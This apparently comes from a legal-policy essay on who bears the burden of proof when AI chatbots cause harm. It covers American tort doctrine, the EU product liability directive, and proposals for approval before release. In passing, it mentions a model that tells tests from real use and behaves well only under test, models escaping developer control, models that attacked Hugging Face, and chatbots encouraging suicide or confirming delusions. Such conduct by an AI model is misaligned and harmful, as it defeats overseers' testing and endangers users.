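A plaintiff can sometimes prove causation without an expert when a product lacks an obvious safety device. Florence Campbell was riding a San Francisco bus when it turned sharply and threw her across the aisle. There was no bar in front of her seat to grab. Her evidence was her own testimony and photographs of the bus. The trial judge dismissed the case, but Bird (1982), in *Campbell v. General Motors Corp*, held for a unanimous court that jurors could infer from common experience that a handrail would have prevented the fall. Bird added that requiring certainty would let a manufacturer win because it had left out the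 safeguard. Anna could argue that her chatbot lacked the drug-interaction check, but a judge would probably still want an expert, because few jurors know whether such a check would have changed the answer.

The alternative design for an AI system could be an added check like this one, different training, stricter instructions from the deployer, or a refusal to answer. Each would also change the answers that other people get. Tobriner discussed a car whose fuel tank exploded in a collision. Moving the tank might have prevented the explosion but made more common accidents worse. Ramakrishnan's example is questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that has to pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm has a reason to make the model refuse far too often.

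Under *Barker*, the developer can at least tell the jury about those other users. The result may then depend on what counts as the design. The developer will nearly always win if jurors weigh everything useful about the chatbot against Anna's bleed, but she has a real chance if they weigh only the benefits of leaving out the check. Tobriner's phrase, the "challenged design", favours the narrower comparison. Developers would also have to weigh the design's benefits against its risks. According to the law firm Severson, in a case about equipment that had backed over somebody's foot, a California court found the manufacturer's evidence inadequate when its expert merely attested to certain benefits of the design.

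### Ramakrishnan's proposal for AI models

Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a malfunction doctrine within negligence law, where it would also cover AI systems that don't count as products. A claimant who showed that a model had plainly malfunctioned would meet her burden of production on breach. The jury would then be allowed, but not required, to find the developer careless without expert testimony or any other evidence of breach.

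Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers humanlike behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong) if a person did it. The second covers behaviour that defeats a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. A chatbot would meet either definition if it encouraged a user to kill himself, or confirmed a user's delusion that his family was plotting to murder him. He reasons that a careful developer would normally have detected such a tendency, so the developer either skipped a precaution or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

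He also thinks claimants will struggle to find experts. Many of the people who understand these models used to work for the companies that build them, may still own shares in those companies, and depend on them for access to new systems.

One drawback of the proposal is that claimants would have less reason to investigate how companies make decisions, and such investigations have exposed dangerous products in other industries. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make a person with a good case spend more for the public's benefit. He also expects lawyers to keep investigating, because proof of serious wrongdoing raises damages. The complaint in *Raine*, for example, alleges that OpenAI rushed its model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

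The proposal would help the families in the suicide cases more than it would help Anna. A wrong answer about ibuprofen doesn't resemble an intentional tort, and it's debatable whether it defeats a clear safety expectation, since developers commonly warn that chatbots make mistakes. Anna also already has some evidence of breach from the former employee. The families would reach the jury on breach if they could show that the chatbot encouraged the death. But OpenAI's main defence in *Raine* is that the chatbot did not cause the death, and the proposal doesn't shift the burden of proof on causation.

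### The American Law Institute and the legislatures

Judges could adopt any of this without new legislation, and the American Law Institute may influence whether they do. In 2024 it announced a project on AI liability led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University (*ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The project's page, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, lists Ramakrishnan among the people involved and says the aim is to develop principles based on existing tort doctrines. The Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* leaves open a more comprehensive approach later. Only members and participants can see the drafts, and the finished principles will not bind any court. But many judges follow the Institute's work, so its choice of burden could still matter a great deal.

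Lawmakers have so far mostly dealt with questions related to the burden of proof, not the burden itself. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers. Claimants would no longer have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product, as in *Garcia*, but the classification alone wouldn't shift either burden.

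Hilbert proposes a more direct rule, a rebuttable presumption that a system is defective whenever it causes a foreseeable category of harm. The company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. This is harsher than *Barker*, under which a manufacturer can win by showing that a safer design would have been too expensive or not useful enough, though a court might weigh the same factors when deciding whether an alternative design was "reasonable". The presumption would also apply broadly. It is foreseeable that a general-purpose chatbot will sometimes give wrong medical advice, so the presumption would cover nearly every medical injury that a claimant could trace to one.

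### Whether a shift makes developers pay for every bad outcome

Critics of burden-shifting worry that a claimant needs too little evidence to trigger it. If testimony and photographs were enough against General Motors, a screenshot and a hospital bill might be enough against OpenAI. The number of possible claims is also far larger. Hilbert cites figures of 900 million weekly users and more than 20 billion weekly messages for ChatGPT. If one message in a million contained dangerous advice, there would be about 20,000 such messages a week. The developer would have to defend its design repeatedly, and a company that must spend $500,000 to defeat a $100,000 claim has a good reason to settle, even if its design is sound.

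Supporters reply that the developer can still rebut the claim. Tobriner wrote that *Barker* does not make the manufacturer an insurer for every injury its product causes. That reply is convincing where only the burden of production moves, since a developer can nearly always find an expert to testify. The New York rule shows how quickly the claimant can then lose the benefit of the shift. The reply is weaker where the burden of persuasion moves and nobody has good evidence, because the developer then loses even though nobody has shown that the design was bad. The cost of defending against weak claims is a problem under either rule, though Ramakrishnan notes that judges can dismiss some of them early.

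The chance to rebut also gives developers a reason to be careful when a disaster would bankrupt them. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cause $5 trillion in damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the safer one. If the developer must pay regardless of care, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Being able to escape liability by persuading a jury that it took reasonable care would give it that reason. This supports shifting the burden instead of abolishing the need for fault, but only if juries can tell careful developers from careless ones.

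Shifting the burden also would not create liability for every bad outcome, because *Barker* and Ramakrishnan's proposal both leave the claimant with the burden of persuasion on causation. American courts have shifted that burden only in unusual situations, such as *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters fired carelessly and the injured man could not tell whose shot had hit him. Anna's problem is different because she knows which chatbot she used.

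## The view that the burden should shift: the European Union's presumptions

Courts in the European Union will soon presume causation, as well as a defect, in some cases. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, which required the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and offered no presumptions. The injured person still starts with that burden, but courts must ease it in several situations. The EU's 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive.

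The new rules cover products that companies place on the EU market, or first put into service there, on or after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A chatbot released earlier could still come under the new rules, because the European Parliament and Council treat a substantially modified product as a new product, whether the change comes from an update or from the system's own continued learning. A routine update probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

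### Products, defects and damage

Software is a product under the directive even if it runs in the cloud and costs nothing, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. If the developer is based outside the EU, Anna can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. No contract can limit their liability to her, so Ball's negotiated terms would not work here.

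Developers may still argue that a chatbot's answer falls outside the directive, since the Parliament and Council say that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). A newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The developer of Anna's chatbot could argue that its advice on ibuprofen was also information. Anna would reply that a newspaper prints what somebody wrote, while a chatbot produces its answer by running software, and the directive is meant to cover damage that software causes when it runs. The judge in *Garcia* made a similar distinction between defects in an app and ideas expressed in it, but no court has yet had to make it under the directive.

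A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Anna doesn't have to propose a safer design, which is where her claim failed under the American risk-utility test. A notice that chatbots make mistakes would not protect the developer, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But she could not win just by pointing to a better model that came out later.

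Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death and injury, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so a user who developed a diagnosed psychosis could claim without a physical injury. The directive does not cover financial loss on its own, discrimination or breaches of privacy.

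### Anna's claim under Articles 9 and 10

Suppose Anna lives in Germany and the developer released her chatbot there in January 2027. A judge will decide her case without a jury. Under Article 10(1) she has the burden of persuasion on defect, damage and causation, and national law sets the standard of proof. German judges must be convinced that a fact is true, which is a higher standard than more likely than not. Her hospital records prove the damage. Her evidence on causation is only evenly balanced, so she would lose on that point by a wider margin than in America.

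Anna can first ask for the developer's evidence. Article 9 requires her to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, which is far less than proving it. The saved conversation, the pharmacy receipt and the hospital records should be enough. The judge can then order the developer to disclose its test results on drug interactions and any record of the former employee's warning. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge must consider trade secrets, but it can oblige the developer to compile new documents from its data and present them in a form Anna can understand. The developer can also ask for Anna's evidence, such as the medical history of her ulcer, if it shows that it needs this evidence for its defence.

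Article 10(2) then gives her three ways to have the defect presumed:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence. Anna has to prove nothing more about the defect.
- Anna proves, to the ordinary German standard, that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A missing activity log could be enough if the law required one, and so could a breach of some duties under the EU's AI Act.
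- Anna proves that an obvious malfunction caused her injury during foreseeable use. The Parliament and Council's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

The malfunction route is less useful than it looks. A wrong answer that appears in 8% of runs is hardly an obvious malfunction like an exploding bottle. Anna would also have to prove that the answer caused the bleeding, which she can't do. Families who sued over a suicide would have the same problem proving causation, even if the chatbot's encouragement was an obvious malfunction.

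If the developer complies and its own tests show that the model often approved dangerous combinations of medicines, the judge could find the model defective on that evidence without any presumption. Article 10(3) would then help Anna with causation, because a court must presume the causal link once it is established that the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect in question". Bleeding is the typical result of taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, so Anna would not have to prove anything more about what caused her own stomach bleeding.

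Article 10(5) lets the developer rebut any of these presumptions, and it could use its ulcer expert to do so. The directive does not set out how strong the rebuttal must be, so countries may differ, as the federal and Californian presumptions do. In Germany, section 292 of the Code of Civil Procedure normally requires the party opposing a statutory presumption to prove the contrary. Anna would therefore win there if the evidence were evenly balanced, but she would lose in a country where the developer only had to raise doubt.

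Article 10(4) is for claimants who still can't prove their case after disclosure. Suppose the test results were ambiguous, and Anna could not prove a defect to the German standard. She would have to persuade the judge that she faced "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. She would need arguments for this but not proof, and she would not have to explain how the model works. If she also showed that the product was probably defective, the court could then presume the defect. The same paragraph lets a court presume causation if the defect is a likely cause of the damage, or presume both defect and causation.

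How much this helps depends on the meaning of "likely", which the directive doesn't define. If a judge normally wants to be about 90% sure (courts don't use such figures) and "likely" means more than 50%, a claimant whose evidence reaches 60% wins only because of the presumption. The presumption could help Anna on the defect, but her evidence on causation reaches only 50%, so she would need Article 10(3) for that. In Ireland the ordinary civil standard is already more likely than not, so the paragraph may not help claimants there unless judges read "likely" as something weaker.

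It is also unclear whether a defect that a court has only presumed counts as "established" for Article 10(3). If it doesn't, the court would treat a developer that refused to disclose anything as having sold a defective product, but Anna would still have to deal with causation separately.

The presumption of causation could also make a developer liable for harm its system did not cause. In the earlier example, the chatbot caused 20 of 100 stomach bleeds, but nobody can tell which 20. Once one claimant had proved the defect, all 100 could ask for the presumption, and the developer could not rebut it in any single case. A judge could avoid this by deciding that the defect does not typically cause such bleeds, but then the 20 people harmed by the chatbot would get nothing.

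### Behaviour that nobody could have discovered

Article 11 lists defences that the developer has to prove. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the product came out. This defence is of little use for a hosted chatbot, because it does not cover defects in software that the developer still controls, including defects caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary one.

The development-risk defence matters more for AI. A developer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Courts look at the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what this developer knew, so a company can't benefit from having failed to look. Anna's developer would have trouble using this defence, since pharmacologists have long known about the interaction and a former employee remembers raising the problem.

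The defence is more promising for behaviour that surprises everybody. If a model that could tell tests from real use behaved well in every test known in 2027, then gave some users dangerous medical advice that no test had predicted, the defence would depend on how a court described the defect. If the defect is that the model sometimes gives false medical advice, the defence fails, because everybody knew that such things happen. If the defect is that the model gives this advice in one particular kind of conversation, perhaps nobody could have found it, and the defence succeeds. Developers will want the narrow description, which would excuse a great deal because nobody can test every possible conversation.

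The Parliament and Council offer some support for the broad one. In their preamble they write that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. They also extend the period that counts, so that a chatbot stays within its developer's control for as long as the developer can update it. If researchers publish in March a way to detect the fault, and the model injures somebody in May, the developer should not be able to rely on the fault having been undetectable in January.

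With this defence, the directive does not quite impose liability regardless of care. It is still better for claimants than negligence, because the developer has the burden of persuasion and must show that nobody could have found the defect, which is harder than showing that a reasonable company would have missed it. Member states may remove the defence, within limits. Finland never had it, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue without it. A Finnish claimant injured by undiscoverable behaviour could therefore win where a German claimant would lose.

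### Industry's objection

Business groups mostly accept that software should count as a product but object to the rules on evidence. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, complains of vague legal standards and, according to Faegre Drinker, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions in Article 10. "Excessive difficulties" is an obvious target because the directive sets no threshold for it. The industry federation BDI says in an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026) that the changes tilt a balanced system against industry and invite abusive suits. It wants courts to read the new provisions narrowly. In *Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) argue that disclosure contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure and that companies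 will have to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions.

The European Commission, which proposed the directive, says in *Liability for defective products* that EU product liability law aims for a fair balance between consumers and producers. The Parliament and Council argue more specifically in the preamble that manufacturers know far more about how their products work, and that a high standard of proof would make the right to compensation worthless in complex cases. They chose a lower standard for the claimant partly to avoid reversing the burden of proof altogether.

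The phrase is vague, as industry says, but that may not matter much for AI. The Parliament and Council list machine learning among the signs of complexity, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works inside. Most people injured by a chatbot could therefore argue that their case is complex, and the dispute would move on to whether a defect was likely. A loose reading of "likely" is a bigger risk for developers, because a judge who accepted a 30% chance as likely would make them pay for many injuries they did not cause.

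Anna bears the burden of proof when she sues, but once a presumption applies, a German court would normally put the burden of persuasion on the developer. The claim that the burden is not reversed is therefore only partly true. Unlike *Barker*, the directive also allows the burden of persuasion to shift for causation.

### How far the member states have got

Many member states will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished by about August (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the new act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria had consulted on a draft, but its government had not put a bill before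 parliament.

This matters to claimants because a directive binds governments, not companies. In a country that hasn't passed a law to implement it, Anna would have to sue under the old law. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't add a presumption that the old law's wording rules out.

National laws also differ, although the directive generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules. Reed Smith and Faegre Drinker point to Finland and Sweden, whose draft laws require less than "excessive" difficulties. If most chatbot cases would meet the stricter test, the lower threshold will matter more for other products than for AI.

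Denmark's draft would make distributors liable in more cases than the directive does. Under the directive, a distributor is liable only if no manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. Denmark proposes to also keep an older rule, under which the distributor has to prove that it was not negligent once the injured person has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link. A Danish shop that sold subscriptions to another company's chatbot could then have to prove that it was not negligent, even though it had no part in building the model. Denmark argues that the directive does not affect this rule because it is a separate rule based on fault. Reed Smith expects distributors to contest that.

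### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission originally planned a companion law for negligence claims. It would have covered harms that product liability leaves out, and applied to people or companies that used an AI system carelessly as well as to those that built it. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* traces the idea to a 2020 resolution in which Parliament asked for operators of high-risk AI to be strictly liable. The Commission's milder proposal of September 2022 kept the need to prove fault.

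Its main presumption was that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. A court would have applied it if the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. The defendant could have rebutted it. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link between fault and output excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a breach of duty if they refused.

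Anna would not have won her case under the proposal. The employee's testimony might have persuaded a court that the developer was careless, and the court could have presumed that this carelessness led to the wrong answer. But Anna would still have had to prove that the answer caused the bleeding. The proposal was designed for claimants who know what the system did to them but can't show why.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, added that member states would have applied the rules differently, according to Euronews (2025). Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive following criticism from US Vice President*, link the decision to JD Vance's attack on regulation at a summit in Paris that week. The timing is consistent with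 their account, but the official reason is also plausible. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes governments as uninterested from the start, partly because the EU was already extending product liability to software.

Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). He accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty and a "Wild West approach" that helps only the largest technology companies, according to the law firm Wiggin. A parliamentary committee voted to keep working on liability rules, but the Commission went ahead with the withdrawal.

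The argument returned in October 2026, in a debate where Socialist and Green members asked for a new liability law and the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That is a weak answer for injured people, because the AI Act regulates companies and doesn't compensate anybody. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Her comparison is not quite right either, because an AI system released after 8 December that injures someone will come under the same product liability rules as the charger.

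The directive leaves out other harms, and other EU laws cover only some of them. Equality law already moves part of the burden to an employer once a rejected applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, and data protection law does something similar when a company misuses personal data. Neither helps a person who loses her savings by following a chatbot's tax advice, or a small business whose records an AI agent deletes. Harm during testing is another gap, which van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover. Hugging Face could not use the directive's presumptions against OpenAI because Hugging Face is a company. OpenAI could also argue that the models that attacked Hugging Face had not yet been placed on the EU market.

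## The view that developers should show safety before release

Anna can sue only after she has bled, even with every presumption in her favour. Some people think the developer should have had to show that its chatbot was safe before anyone could use it. Under this rule, a developer has to persuade a regulator that a system is safe enough for its intended uses, and it can't release the system if the evidence is evenly balanced. Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed a similar rule in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), whose title refers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Tutt's proposed agency would have kept certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the US Senate for a similar review of AI systems. At the same hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested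 licences for the most powerful models.

The main argument is that some harm can't be repaired. A court can make the developer pay Anna's hospital bill, but it can't give a dead user's family anything comparable. A large enough disaster would also cost more than the developer could pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion takes a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The risk costs the public $10 billion on average, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its average loss is only $0.5 billion. The threat of lawsuits therefore makes it consider only a twentieth of the risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that new models already posed real risks to cybersecurity and that "biological risks may soon follow".

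Supporters also point out that the developer chooses the risk, since it decides how long to test and when to release, and that it collects the revenue. Many of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. For example, an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's computers could endanger patients who have never used a chatbot.

This reasoning draws on the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This weak version lets a government act on incomplete evidence but doesn't reassign the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, states the strong version, which puts the burden on whoever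 proposes the activity. The law professor Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version would forbid almost everything, because precautions can also cause harm. A regulator that blocks a chatbot until somebody proves it safe also blocks its correct medical advice, and nobody has shown that going without that advice is safe.

Sunstein's objection works well against a general rule but less well against one limited to harm that is both vast and permanent. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore much stronger for a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon than for one that gives wrong information about ibuprofen.

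### How drugs and chemicals reach the market

Supporters of requiring approval before release usually point to medicines. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture for toxicity, and about a hundred people died. Congress then made companies file safety evidence with the FDA, but a drug could go on sale automatically if the agency did not object in time. In 1960 a firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the safety data incomplete, and each time the agency's deadline to object started again. She had no proof at first that the drug was dangerous. Doctors abroad then linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies, and the firm later withdrew its application. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required proof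 that drugs work.

A company now begins with laboratory and animal tests and sends the FDA its plan for testing the drug on people. It can start those trials after 30 days unless the agency stops it. The trials usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to several hundred patients, and then to as many as 3,000. The company then files the full results, including the bad ones, along with its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists review the file, and the agency aims to decide on an ordinary new drug application about ten months after accepting it for review. By law it must refuse approval if the tests were inadequate or the results fail to show that the drug is safe, so missing evidence counts against the applicant.

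A drug can count as safe here and still cause harm. Anna's blood thinner makes some patients bleed, but the FDA approved it because its benefits outweigh that risk for the patients described on the label. Trials also miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including any cases, so companies must keep reporting harms after approval.

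American law long put the burden of proof for chemicals on the regulator. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling about 62,000 existing chemicals without testing them. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency and hand over any safety data it had, but didn't have to produce more. It could start production after 90 days unless the agency acted. To order tests, the agency generally had to find first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without tests. To ban a chemical, it needed substantial evidence of such a risk and had to choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw most of it out. Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and the agency now has to make a finding on each new chemical before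 it goes on sale.

The EU chose a different rule in its 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, which has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must file a dossier on its properties, hazards and safe use with the European Chemicals Agency. From ten tonnes, the company must add a safety assessment, and larger volumes require more tests. The agency checks that each dossier is complete but examines only some of them closely. The company therefore bears something like a burden of production, because it must supply evidence, but not a burden of persuasion, because registration doesn't mean the agency has approved the substance.

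REACH reserves the heavier burden for the most dangerous substances. To keep using a substance on the EU's authorisation list, a company must convince the European Commission that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict a substance that isn't on the list, the authorities must themselves show that the risk is unacceptable.

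### AI rules between disclosure and approval

Most AI rules resemble the registration half of REACH, and some require less. The table lists them from the lightest duty to the heaviest, with drug rules at the end for comparison.

| Rule | What the developer must show | To whom | If the evidence of safety is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its safety plan and the tests it ran | The public and a state office | It can release the model |
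| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The public and a state office | It can release the model |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | That its models and practices stand up to an outside assessment | An independent evaluator | It can release the model unless the government steps in |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | That it has assessed and reduced the largest risks | The European Commission's AI Office | It can release the model, but the office can later order it off the market |
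| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | That the system meets the act's requirements | Often only itself, sometimes an outside body | It can't lawfully sell the system |
| American drug law | That the drug is safe and effective | The FDA | It can't sell the drug |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but must prove that the company broke the law, for example by ignoring its own framework. A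 developer that honestly reports worrying test results may still release the model.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend a system in which companies choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. They argue that this produces evidence that later laws can use. But they also write that California's SB 53 should not be the last word, and they expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its release. That would be a heavier burden than any California has imposed.

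New York came closer to requiring developers to show safety before release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model (one of the most powerful models) if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would still have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable, so developers would not have had to prove anything before release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The act takes effect in January 2027.

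The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and the systems built on them. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a report, normally before release, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, but they don't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, fine a developer or order a model off the market.

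High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or sorts emergency patients, need a conformity assessment before sale. The company compiles technical documents, tests the system against the act's requirements and signs a declaration that it complies. For most uses on the act's list, the company does this assessment itself. Medical software usually also needs a certificate under separate rules, and the company has to persuade an outside body to issue it. A hospital's triage assistant would probably need this certificate, but Anna's chatbot could run on the same model without one, as long as its developer didn't present it as a medical product.

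These duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, and the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the changes on 26 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News March 26 2026*, 2026). Parliament and the member states' governments both favoured December 2027 for uses listed in the act and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Nobody proposed barring sales until then, so the delay leaves customers with less proof of safety in the meantime.

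In the United States, the main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that, under a draft from June, licensed auditors would have reviewed whether companies followed their own frameworks and whether their safeguards were adequate. Reviewing the safeguards themselves moves a rule closer to requiring approval, since a company can follow its own framework fully and still have inadequate safeguards.

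President Trump's administration has kept its testing programme voluntary. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* describes a June 2026 executive order that offers 30 days of testing before release and states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law. Anthropic then needed permission, much as a drug company does, but under export control law and without a settled procedure like the FDA's.

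### Anthropic's draft bill

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to stop releases, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The company also urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and a spokesperson confirmed the draft was the company's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

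The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, outside evaluators would examine the largest developers' models every 180 days, and a court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. Rijo describes the 37-page text as unfinished, with blanks for some of the penalties and time limits.

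Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington to suspend anything. The department would have to make its own detailed case, which the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. When a court reviews an agency's findings of fact, it normally asks whether the evidence reasonably supports them, so an agency that picks one side of an even argument usually wins. Under the draft, the judge would weigh the evidence afresh, and Commerce would lose if the two sides were evenly balanced.

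If critics had to prove that a new model was dangerous, its developer could release it even when experts were evenly split on whether it would help beginners make a dangerous virus. A drug with such doubtful evidence of safety would stay off the market.

The standard of proof would matter less than it seems. Under the ordinary civil standard, Commerce would have to show that an imminent risk more likely than not existed, not that a disaster was more likely than not. A 5% chance of a thousand deaths next month is a serious risk, and the department could prove that such a chance existed. Proving that the risk was imminent would be harder. Before release, most of the danger depends on what unknown users will later do with the model, and a developer's lawyers would argue that such a danger can't be called imminent. This problem would exist even under the ordinary standard, though raising the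 standard to clear and convincing evidence would make it worse.

The draft therefore splits the two burdens. Developers would supply much of the evidence by submitting to evaluations, while Commerce would carry the burden of persuasion. Under the old American law on chemicals, the regulator often had no test results at all. Commerce would have results, but they would help only if the evaluators did their job. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. Hashim objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

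Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft would have the judge consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm that the model might do if the judge refused. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make an order harder to get than it is today. The draft would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and other federal bodies from suspending one at all. Bot Mutiny notes that none of the summer's known incidents with AI agents appears to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. On that evidence, an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would justify a suspension only if Commerce could show that something much worse was about to happen.

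Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered critics of the company's draft bill in a post. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints much of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino acknowledged the complaint that the draft puts too high a burden of proof on the Commerce Department, and argued that a power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". But Cimino also wrote that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", and described the aim as something like the emergency rules for workplaces and chemicals. Cimino added that the draft took its thresholds from Californian law and left export controls and other national security powers unchanged. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides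 state laws.

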